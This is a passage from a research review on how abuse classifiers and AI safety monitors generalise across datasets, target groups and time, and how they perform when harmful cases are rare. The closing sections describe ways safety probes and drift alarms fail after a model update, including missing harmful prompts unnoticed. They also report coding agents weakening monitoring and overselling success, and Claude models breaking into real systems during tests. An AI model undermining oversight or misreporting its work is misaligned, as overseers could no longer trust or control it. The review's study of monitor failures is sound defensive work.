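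Unlike the word penalties that Bose and colleagues tested, this method needs no posts from the new dataset. It only requires someone to notice which topics are peculiar to the source dataset, so it is one of the few remedies a developer can use without examples of the new kind of abuse. But the gains were small, and the improved classifier still missed 70% of sexist tweets and 60% of racist ones.

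### Misses that may be disagreements about the label

Some of the tweets the classifier missed may not be toxic by the definition it was trained on. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines count a tweet as hateful if it criticises a minority without a well-founded argument, or supports a hashtag such as #BanIslam. They also count an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic if its author has an offensive screen name. A calmly worded tweet that meets these criteria might not drive anyone out of a Wikipedia discussion, so recall of 26% and 35% probably understates how well the classifier recognises toxicity in the Wikipedia sense.

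Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, measured how far such labels differ across six datasets. They compared categories by averaging the word vectors of each category's posts. Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" tweets were closer to "toxic" Wikipedia comments than to "misogynous" posts in a dataset of tweets about women, so labels that sound alike can cover rather different posts. But similar vocabulary did not guarantee transfer either. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier, trained on toxic Wikipedia comments, missed about three-quarters of those sexist tweets.

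Fortuna and colleagues also ran the six datasets through Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built by Jigsaw and Google that uses almost the same definition of toxicity as the Wikipedia dataset. Perspective did best on the broad categories "toxicity" and "offensive" and much worse on racism and threats. Its results for "hate speech" varied across datasets. The comparison uses F1 scores, which also depend on how common each category is in its dataset.

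In a much larger follow-up experiment on transfer between datasets, the same team (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2021) trained 1,698 classifiers on nine datasets, after giving equivalent categories the same name. Classifiers trained on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" posts transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". The training category, the target category and the share of unfamiliar words all helped predict a classifier's score on another dataset. A classifier also needed a good score on its own dataset to do well on another, but the Waseem and Hovy classifiers show that this isn't enough.

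Test labels can also be plainly wrong. *Digital Guardians* (2025) found a comment in a German test set that the set's builders had labelled harmless, contrary to their own rules. Differences in definition also persist, and *xList-Hate* (2026) lists them among the main obstacles to transfer between datasets. Dividing the missed sexist and racist tweets between the two causes would require relabelling them under the Wikipedia definition. The alternative is to keep the definition fixed and withhold one kind of abuse from training.

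### Withholding one target group

Three teams tried to do this and got very different results.

Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, used a single dataset, HateXplain, whose annotators followed one set of rules. They trained a small neural network on posts about one subject (race, religion or sexual orientation) and tested it on posts about the other two. Toraman and colleagues collected 100,000 English and 100,000 Turkish tweets, each set split evenly across five topics. Five annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, combined four existing datasets. For each of ten target groups, they took equal amounts of hate speech from each dataset, so that no single dataset's definition would dominate, and set the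 share of hateful posts at 30%.

| Study | Measure | Familiar target or topic | Unfamiliar target or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | Macro-F1, three classes | 48 | 45 |
| Toraman and colleagues, English | Weighted F1, three classes | 82 | About 96% of the score of a classifier trained on that topic |
| Yoder and colleagues | F1, hateful class | 69 | 32 |

The choice of measure explains part of the contrast. Toraman and colleagues used weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, and only 7% of the English tweets are hateful. If a classifier's F1 on hateful tweets were 50 on its own topic and 0 on another, its weighted score would fall by less than 4 points out of 82, or about 4%. This is as large as the average loss the team reported, so a classifier could recover 96% of its score and still do far worse on hateful tweets. In the Turkish data, where 28%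 of tweets are hateful, classifiers recovered only 92% of the score.

The harmless posts probably matter as well. Ludwig and colleagues chose HateXplain because its annotators had also recorded which group each harmless post was about. All the posts in a training set were therefore about the same group, so a mention of Muslims, for instance, could not by itself separate hateful posts from harmless ones. Yoder and colleagues also included harmless posts with no recorded target. If many of these mention no group, a classifier trained on hate against Jews can score well on that kind of hate by flagging posts that mention Jews, but it will then miss hate against other groups.

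Ludwig and colleagues' result is less encouraging than the 3-point loss suggests, because their classifier scored only 48 on its own subject. Random guessing among three classes can reach about 33, so the score had little room to fall. They raised the score on unfamiliar subjects from 45.0 to 47.5 by balancing the classes and adding paraphrases, made by translating posts into another language and back. Adding unlabelled posts about the new subject raised it to 49.8. The classifier labelled the posts it was most confident about and then trained on them. The score on the remaining subject, which had contributed no posts to training, also rose, to 48.8.

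Yoder and colleagues tested classifiers trained on hate against one group on hate against another. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 46, because 30% of the posts are hateful, and only 10 of the 90 train-test pairs scored higher. The classifiers may still have ranked the posts better than chance, but at their existing thresholds they must have missed most of the hate against unfamiliar groups.

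### Which kinds transferred to which

Transfer was better between related targets. Yoder and colleagues merged the groups into three broad categories and obtained the following F1 scores for the hateful class.

| Trained on hate about | Religion | Race or ethnicity | Gender or sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78.5 | 56.3 | 30.2 |
| Race or ethnicity | 73.7 | 76.6 | 41.8 |
| Gender or sexuality | 48.4 | 48.1 | 70.9 |

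A classifier trained on hate about race scored only about 5 points lower on hate about religion than one trained on religion. The two categories overlap, since people often attack Muslims and Jews on both grounds. The researchers also put posts about groups that fit both categories into both collections, which may have inflated the score. Training on either category didn't help much with hate about gender and sexuality. Toraman and colleagues likewise found that gender was the hardest topic in English for classifiers trained on other topics, and that classifiers trained on tweets about sport lost the most performance when tested on other topics.

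Transfer often worked better in one direction than in the other. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, a classifier trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs scored 57 on hate against Jews, but the reverse transfer scored 26. On hate against men, a classifier trained on hate against women scored 59, while one trained on hate against men scored 47. The dataset about women was 15 times as large, so many related examples can be more useful than a few of the right kind.

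The gap between racism and sexism was even wider when the training data came from specialised datasets. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier on a mixture of sexism datasets and another on a mixture of racism datasets, both based on T5, a general-purpose language model. On three of the four sexism test sets, the sexism classifier scored between 83 and 93 in macro-F1 and the racism classifier between 36 and 45. On Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets, the racism classifier scored 87 and the sexism classifier 46. The low scores are close to what a classifier would get by flagging nothing.

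Label definitions contributed to this. In a dataset about misogyny, a tweet attacking immigrants belongs in the "not misogynous" class, which Bourgeade and colleagues treated as normal. Training on such data can teach a classifier that other kinds of hate are harmless. A monitor's developer could make the same mistake by training on a dataset about one kind of misbehaviour and treating everything else in it as safe.

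*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way a classifier becomes tied to particular targets. If the phrase "are terrorists" appears in training only with Muslims as its target, a classifier may not recognise it as derogatory when someone says it of another group. The researchers recombined targets and phrases from PLEAD, a dataset of real posts, so that each phrase appeared equally often with every target, then used language models to write a post around each combination.

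They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, to pick out threats in the posts. When trained on real posts, it scored 73.8 on real posts and 56.6 on recombined ones. When trained on a similar number of recombined posts, it scored 76.1 on recombined posts and 73.0 on real ones. Some of the synthetic posts read oddly, which may account for part of the 17-point drop. But their oddness can't easily explain why training on them lowered the score on real posts by only 0.8 points. Apparently, new combinations of familiar targets and phrases can cause a large drop even without any new kind of abuse.

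### Explicit and implicit abuse of a new kind

The COVID-19 pandemic brought a wave of anti-Asian abuse with its own vocabulary, which made it a natural test. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) trained classifiers on pre-pandemic data and tested them on two sets of pandemic tweets. They called a tweet explicitly abusive if its insults, profanity or rudeness made it recognisable as abuse without knowledge of the pandemic. In one set, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% in a sample from the other.

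| Trained on | F1, mostly explicit set | F1, mostly implicit set | AUC, mostly explicit set | AUC, mostly implicit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 69 | 27 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Founta tweets | 65 | 29 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the difference. Abusive tweets make up 43% of the explicit set and 19% of the implicit one, so flagging everything would score 60 on the first and 32 on the second. AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, shows a smaller gap. Still, both classifiers did worse on the implicit set than flagging everything would. One of the tweets they missed claimed that "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

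To find out how much the larger Wikipedia dataset had helped, Nejadgholi and colleagues trained another classifier with only 1,294 abusive Wikipedia comments, all of them explicit. Its AUC was 0.58 on the implicit set and 0.71 on the explicit set, nearly as good as the 0.74 of the classifier trained on the larger dataset.

Bourgeade and colleagues measured classifiers' recall on 6,196 tweets about different groups that annotators had judged hateful but not openly so. Their sexism classifier caught 1% of the tweets about Muslims, and their racism classifier caught 63%. A classifier trained on the hateful and normal Founta tweets, which cover many kinds of hate, caught 82% of the tweets about Muslims and 79% of those about Black people, but only 47% of those about immigrants. The higher figures look much better than the pandemic result, but the test contained no harmless tweets, so it could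 not measure false alarms. A classifier could score well on the tweets about Muslims by flagging almost any mention of them.

Even a little training data from the pandemic helped a lot. Nejadgholi and colleagues trained a classifier on the 2,319 tweets in the mostly explicit pandemic set and tested it on the mostly implicit one. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the classifier trained on about 44,000 Wikipedia comments and 0.69 for the one trained on about 62,000 Founta tweets.

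## Classifiers tested on later posts, and monitors left in place while the model changes

The pandemic tweets that Nejadgholi and colleagues used for testing contained a new kind of abuse and were also newer than the training data. To study the effect of time separately, researchers split a single dataset in two ways. A random split puts posts from the whole period into both the training and test sets. A chronological split puts the earliest posts in the training set and the latest in the test set, which is closer to how a classifier is used.

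### The same posts split at random and by date

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared the two splits on five datasets in four languages. For the chronological split, they trained on the first 70% of posts and tested on the last 15%. They split the abusive and harmless posts separately, so the training and test sets have the same share of abuse. The macro-F1 scores below come from RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained on more text) for the English datasets and from BERT for the others.

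| Dataset | Time span | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, by date | Miss rate, random | Miss rate, by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (English) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16% | 60% |
| Sanguinetti (Italian) | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 50% | 69% |
| Pereira-Kohatsu (Spanish) | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 45% | 58% |
| Jiang (Chinese) | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 36% | 25% |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 16% | 23% |

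The English miss rates come from a stronger RoBERTa model already trained on 11 datasets of hate and toxicity. Even this model missed 60% of the later abusive tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection. On the Spanish tweets, macro-F1 fell by less than a point while the miss rate rose by 13 points. The classifier flagged fewer tweets but was right more often when it did, and these two effects nearly cancelled out in macro-F1.

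Classifiers mostly had larger losses on datasets with longer time spans, but they lost less than a point on the Chinese dataset, which covers eight years. Jin and colleagues attribute this to how the posts were collected. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, tweets about the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, one of the search terms, appear only from 2015, around when the test period begins. In the later tweets, the words most strongly tied to abuse were "kat" and "#mkr". The classifier often missed attacks that named a contestant, but tended to catch those that also contained a word such as "girls". The Chinese posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", and all concern a single subject, sexism.

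The Italian tweets fit this explanation less well. Their collectors also used neutral search terms, yet macro-F1 fell by nearly 10 points. That estimate is noisy, since the reported accuracy implies only about 80 hateful tweets in the test set. The amount of new vocabulary doesn't explain the pattern either, because splitting by date reduced the overlap between training and test vocabulary about twice as much for the Chinese posts as for the Italian ones.

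A change of authors may also have contributed to the loss on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. A few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets, and if those accounts were active at different times, splitting the data by date would also partly separate authors. This is an inference, because Jin and colleagues did not compare who wrote the tweets in the two periods.

Removing words tied to particular topics narrowed the gap between the two splits from 12.9 to 9.7 points, but it did not improve the classifier. The score on later tweets fell from 74.7 to 72.1, and the gap narrowed only because the score on the random split fell further, from 87.6 to 81.8.

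The later tweets were not inherently harder to classify. OpenAssistant, a general-purpose language model that received only an instruction to identify abuse, scored 64.3 on the random split and 71.5 on the chronological one. It trailed RoBERTa by 19 points on the random split but led it by 5 on the later tweets. Jin and colleagues suggest that the later tweets were easier for OpenAssistant because more of them contained swear words (8.4% against 5.6%).

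### Falling scores and falling prevalence

Jin and colleagues kept the share of abuse constant, but other studies of change over time did not. Florio and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on about 11,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. For an Italian version of BERT, F1 on hateful tweets fell from 56 to 33 over those six months. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, cite this drop as one that would severely limit a classifier's use.

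However, the share of hateful tweets fell from 32.5% to 8.6% over the same months. The classifier's recall rose from 54% to 71%, and its false alarm rate, inferred from its precision, rose from about 17% to 24%. Its average accuracy over the two classes therefore rose from about 68% to 73%. The classifier was no worse at telling the classes apart, and its F1 fell because hateful tweets were rarer.

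Florio and colleagues also trained the model on recent data, using all the monthly samples from September to January. This raised F1 on the February tweets from 33 to 43. Adding the 11,000 older tweets to these samples lowered it to 41. But the February gain from recent data came from flagging fewer tweets. The false alarm rate fell from about 24% to 9%, the miss rate rose from 29% to 46%, and average accuracy stayed about the same. In November and December, however, recent data improved average accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

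The same problem affects a newer and larger comparison, *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), which asked 20 language models to label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 without giving them training examples. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 fell from 76 to 60 on hateful posts while staying at about 74 on harmless ones. *Hatevolution* describes the drop as a failure to keep up with changes in hate speech.

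The results can also be used to estimate how common hate was in each year. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled a post hateful, so its F1 on harmless posts is 2*q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the share of posts that were harmless. That score was 67 in 2017 and 83 in 2022, so about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 30% in 2022. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's two F1 scores gives a recall of about 81% in both years and a false alarm rate that rose from about 31% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, F1 on hateful posts would still have fallen to about 64, so most of GPT-4o's apparent decline came from the falling share of hateful posts.

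### Gradual drift, sudden events and deliberate rewording

Comparing two classifiers on the same later posts avoids this problem, because the share of abuse is the same for both. Justen and colleagues did this with 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, 6.5% of which professional moderators had rejected. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equal number from the whole period, then tested both on held-back comments from the last eight months. The classifier trained on the first year had an overall F1 of 59.0, compared with 63.2 for the one trained on the whole period.

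| Test month | Trained on the first year | Trained on the whole period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| January 2020 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 1.0 |
| February 2020 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 4.3 |
| March 2020 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 11.7 |
| April 2020 | 53.2 | 61.7 | 8.5 |
| June 2020 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 9.9 |

Justen and colleagues distinguish gradual drift, in which small changes in language and topics add up, from abrupt change, and their results show both. The difference was 1 to 5 points before March 2020, when the pandemic came to dominate the news, and 8 to 12 points afterwards. No rate of decay measured before March would have predicted that jump. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the March and April comments but was absent from the first classifier's training data.

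In a second test, the researchers divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 31 points on later periods, but by little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that newer comments still contain much of the older vocabulary because news coverage builds on older stories. Training on new data and testing on old data could therefore make a classifier look more durable than it is.

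They recommend regular retraining but did not test it. The closest they came was the classifier trained on the whole period, with about a third of its training comments from the eight test months. Including those comments made the drop in F1 smaller, but it still fell from 69 to 57.

New words are part of gradual drift, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested their effect separately. They used 341 pairs of sentences, with one word in the second sentence replaced by a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. The models' rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks did not reliably predict their rankings on these pairs or on the dated Reddit posts. The correlations were mostly negative, but all were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

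People also reword their posts deliberately to get past a filter, and posts written before the filter existed can't show how they will do it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) introduces a benchmark of timestamped prompts for studying this problem, with 3,900 that try to override a model's safety training and 19,650 harmless ones, all from February to December 2023. Because human labels are expensive, the paper proposes retraining the detector on labels it assigns itself. This could help the detector keep up with small variations on known attacks, but if it mistakes a new attack for a harmless prompt, retraining could reinforce the mistake.

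### Probes that stay the same after a model update

An abuse classifier gives the same post the same score every year, but a probe may not, because its input is the activations of another model. If a developer updates that model and leaves the probe in place, the same prompt can get a different score even though the users and their misbehaviour haven't changed.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then changed the models in 12 ways and measured the probes' AUC again. Quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with less precision, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning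 combined with quantization did so in 54%. The probes for personal information were the most fragile.

Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the relevant information was still in the models. He also tried mapping the new activations back towards the old ones, which needs no labels. This succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, though success required only recovering half of the lost AUC or bringing AUC above 0.70.

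AUC measures only how a probe ranks prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also measured false alarms at a fixed threshold. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept both fixed while replacing the model with a publicly released successor. Across 18 tests of 16 such updates, AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 tests and fell by more than half in another. Duan's criteria, which are based on AUC, would not have flagged any of the 18.

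| Model update | False alarm rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 15 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2, a later stage of training | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

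In the first Mistral update, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would overwhelm human reviewers but be easy to notice. The failure after the second update is more dangerous because the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before and also raised fewer false alarms, so an operator might take the drop in alerts as a good sign. Only one of the 18 tests showed this pattern, which is too few to say how common it is.

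How much the false alarm rate changes depends on how far the scores move. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false alarm rate at threshold *T* is then

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and flags 15%. For the second group of updates they tested, Shire and Kim found that the change in mean and standard deviation accounted for the change in the false alarm rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90.5% of 63 measurements.

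Most of the large changes were in the first group, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of that group's 9 tests. In the second group, which mostly covered updates to models already trained to follow instructions, it doubled or halved in 3 of 9. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference. In a separate experiment on one Mistral model, fine-tuning on safety data moved the false alarm rate further from its target than fine-tuning on general instructions did. After 25 training steps, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target with one safety dataset and 1.6 times with the general one.

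The operator can correct the false alarm rate by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target without any new labels. It did not always restore detection. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. Duan's method of mapping activations back was less reliable for correcting the false alarm rate, and one version left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

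Unlike most remedies for abuse classifiers, resetting the threshold needs no examples of what the monitor should catch, so it can limit false alarms before a new kind of misbehaviour appears. However, it doesn't help the probe recognise that misbehaviour.

### Alarms that detect a change in scores

Operators could also watch for signs that a monitor's inputs have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm of this kind on four safety classifiers, including the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. It compares the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

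*D* = the largest value of |*F*recent(*s*) − *F*reference(*s*)| over all scores *s*

Here *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. If 90% of the earlier scores but only 50% of the recent ones are below 0.2, *D* is at least 0.4. The alarm goes off when *D* exceeds a threshold set on streams of harmless prompts.

In each of 800 runs, Leong fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known attacks. In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off only after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to go off after the change. In the other 106 runs, it went off too early, on the unchanged stream, or both.

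Leong states that this measures whether changed scores are detected, not whether lost accuracy is. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so a classifier that correctly gave the new prompts high scores would also set off the alarm. The alarm would not go off if a classifier gave a new kind of harmful prompt the same low scores as harmless ones. In one of the five conditions, for example, the alarm went off even though the test software had cut off long texts after 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts. A condition labelled "temporal" did not test the classifier on later data, because Leong inserted known attacks at a chosen point without using their dates.

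Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, though recalibrating on representative traffic should reduce this. The alarm also often misses new kinds of prompts when they are rare. In a simulation, the new kind had to make up about 20% of incoming prompts before the alarm detected the change in at least 80% of runs. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to respond.

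## A random day of Twitter: what happens when bad cases are rare

Hate speech makes up far less of a real platform's traffic than the 20% that Leong's alarm needed. *HateDay* tested how classifiers cope with ordinary traffic, starting from every public tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. After excluding retweets, it sampled 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral.

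On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, with rates from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a group were more common everywhere, outnumbering hateful tweets 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

Prevalence also depends on the definition. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and applied Twitter's own policy, which protected groups defined by traits such as race, religion and gender. Under that policy, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages. Political hate probably explains much of the difference from *HateDay*, which includes it in its definition and found that it made up as much as 66% of hate in German.

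*HateDay* tested public classifiers on these tweets, on existing academic datasets pooled by language, and on HateCheck, a suite of short posts written to expose known weaknesses. Mean average precision, out of 100, was 9.4 on the random tweets, 40 on the academic datasets and 87.2 on HateCheck.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Average precision would fall on random tweets even if the classifiers were just as good at telling hateful posts from others. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its results on a million posts depend on how many of them are hateful.

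| Share hateful | Hateful posts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 350,000 | 315,000 | 32,500 | 91% |
| 0.7% | 7,000 | 6,300 | 49,650 | 11% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 100 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The miss rate and false alarm rate are the same in every row. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate must be about recall times prevalence, which is 0.6% when 0.7% of posts are hateful and 0.009% when one in 10,000 is.

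Researchers knew about this problem well before *HateDay*. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports 82% accuracy on equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets, but warns that real traffic probably contains thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one. With 1,000 safe tweets for each hateful one, only about one flag in 220 would be correct if the classifier were right 82% of the time on both kinds.

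The three average precision scores also have different baselines, because a random ranking scores about the share of posts that are hateful. One English classifier scored 0.6 on the random tweets, where chance is about 0.4. It scored 21.7 on the academic datasets and 65.9 on HateCheck, where most of the posts are hateful. A classifier can therefore get a respectable-looking score on HateCheck even if it ranks hateful tweets little better than chance.

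A result from the 2026 study gives a rough idea of how much rarity alone can lower precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. With the best trained classifier for each language, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, only about 4.5% of the tweets in that top group are hateful. If 35% of all tweets were hateful and the classifiers' error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 90%.

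Rarity is therefore more than enough to explain a fall from 40 to 9.4. The academic scores might even seem low, perhaps because keyword searches collect harmless posts that are unusually hard to tell from hate. *HateDay* doesn't give the share of hateful posts in its academic datasets, so we can't tell exactly how much of the fall is due to rarity.

However, rarity does not easily explain why the order of the classifiers changed. On the Spanish academic data, RoBERTuito scored 72.6 and Perspective API scored 50.9. On the random Spanish tweets, RoBERTuito scored 8.2 and Perspective scored 34.1. When hateful posts are rare, a classifier's score depends more on the posts it ranks highest, which could shift the order somewhat. But Perspective went from well behind to a fourfold lead, which suggests that the academic data misrepresented how the two compare. Some of the public classifiers had probably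 trained on posts in the pooled academic datasets, so their academic scores may partly be in-dataset scores. *HateDay* attributes Perspective's lead to its developers' efforts to optimise it for real traffic and unfamiliar data.

### Insults near the top, political hate further down

Offensive tweets that aren't hateful lower the classifiers' precision. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000, and they outnumbered hateful tweets among these 50 in five of the twelve samples, including English and Arabic. Swear words and insults raise a classifier's score whether or not the tweet attacks a group. Davidson and colleagues identified this problem in 2017, but it lowers precision more in a random sample, where offensive tweets greatly outnumber hateful ones.

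Some of the high-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate in order to object to it. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without seeing the conversation.

*HateDay* also examined the hateful tweets that scored outside the top 1%. Political hate was over-represented among them in 10 of the 12 samples, and hate about gender in 7. Hate about religion was under-represented in 10. Tweets that annotators had disagreed about were also more common among the missed tweets, so some of these errors were on cases that people find hard too.

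Political hate is also where the academic datasets have the largest gap. In two-thirds of the samples, it made up a much larger share of real hate than of the targets that dataset builders had chosen to study. To measure such mismatches, the researchers listed, for each language or country, the share *a* of datasets that cover each target and the share *b* of real hate aimed at it. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

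similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

Similarity is 1 if the proportions match exactly and 0 if the lists share no target. Across the 12 samples, the best classifier's average precision had a correlation of 0.76 with similarity and −0.47 with the amount of labelled data, though the second was not statistically significant. The figures for the eight languages show why more data did not seem to help.

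| Language | Labelled posts available | Best average precision on random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 590,142 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| Arabic | 464,260 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| Turkish | 115,408 | 6.5 ± 3.8 |
| German | 60,680 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
| Spanish | 34,811 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| French | 18,071 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | 11.1 ± 5.9 |

French has 3% as many labelled posts as English, but its score is more than three times as high. This agrees with Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's finding that tripling the number of Wikipedia comments didn't help detect abusive tweets.

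The correlation with target coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. With 12 data points, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. Average precision also rises with prevalence, and India has both the highest prevalence of hate and the highest average precision, 42.9, so prevalence may explain part of the correlation. No one changed the coverage of a training set and measured the effect.

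The result for Nigeria is closer to a direct comparison. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9 there, while Perspective scored 8.6. Some of that lead may come from a shared definition, because the *HateDay* guidelines drew partly on those used to train the Nigerian classifier.

Small numbers limit the other results as well. The Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, and Perspective's score there is 9.1 ± 6.1. If a classifier caught 25 of those 31, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 91%. All the tweets come from one day on one platform, and the team could not test the private classifiers that platforms use. Two small language models given only a written instruction mostly did worse than trained classifiers.

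### How many tweets people would have to read

With precision this low, a platform that deleted every flagged tweet would remove a great deal of legitimate speech. It could instead have people read the tweets with the highest scores. *NaijaHate* (2024), an earlier study of Nigerian Twitter, where 0.16% of tweets were hateful, has a formula for the share that people must read:

share read = recall × prevalence / precision

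*HateDay* uses the same formula to estimate how many tweets people would have to review. Catching more than 80% of hate would require them to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. Reading 1% would catch only 20 to 40% of hate in most places. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, reviewers who read 10% of tweets to find 80% of the hate would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they found.

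*HateDay* treats this workload as a serious obstacle, whereas Tonneau and colleagues conclude from much the same data that platforms can afford it. They simulated moderators first reviewing tweets that were both likely to be hateful and already attracting attention, and measured how much engagement with hateful tweets would be prevented by timely removal. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the simulation prevented an average of 24.5% of that engagement across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual global revenue, well below the maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. Reaching 80% in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue.

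The two conclusions are compatible because a classifier can be too imprecise to act alone and still save reviewers most of their work. But the cost estimate depends on tweets being quick to read. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that a moderator earns $20 an hour and reads 100 tweets in that time, and that three moderators read each tweet, which comes to 60 cents per tweet. A record of an AI agent's work can take much longer to check.

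### What a random sample of agent transcripts would need

A test like *HateDay* is practical for some kinds of AI misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyses 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, using language models as judges. In a public collection of such sessions, 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% severe cases of an agent overselling its success. Both are more common than hate was on Twitter, so a few thousand random transcripts would contain dozens of examples.

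The most serious cases are much rarer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An automatic scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found four incidents across seven runs, and all four incidents were already known. If those seven runs were the only cases, a random sample of 240,000 transcripts would have had about a 0.3% chance of containing any of them.

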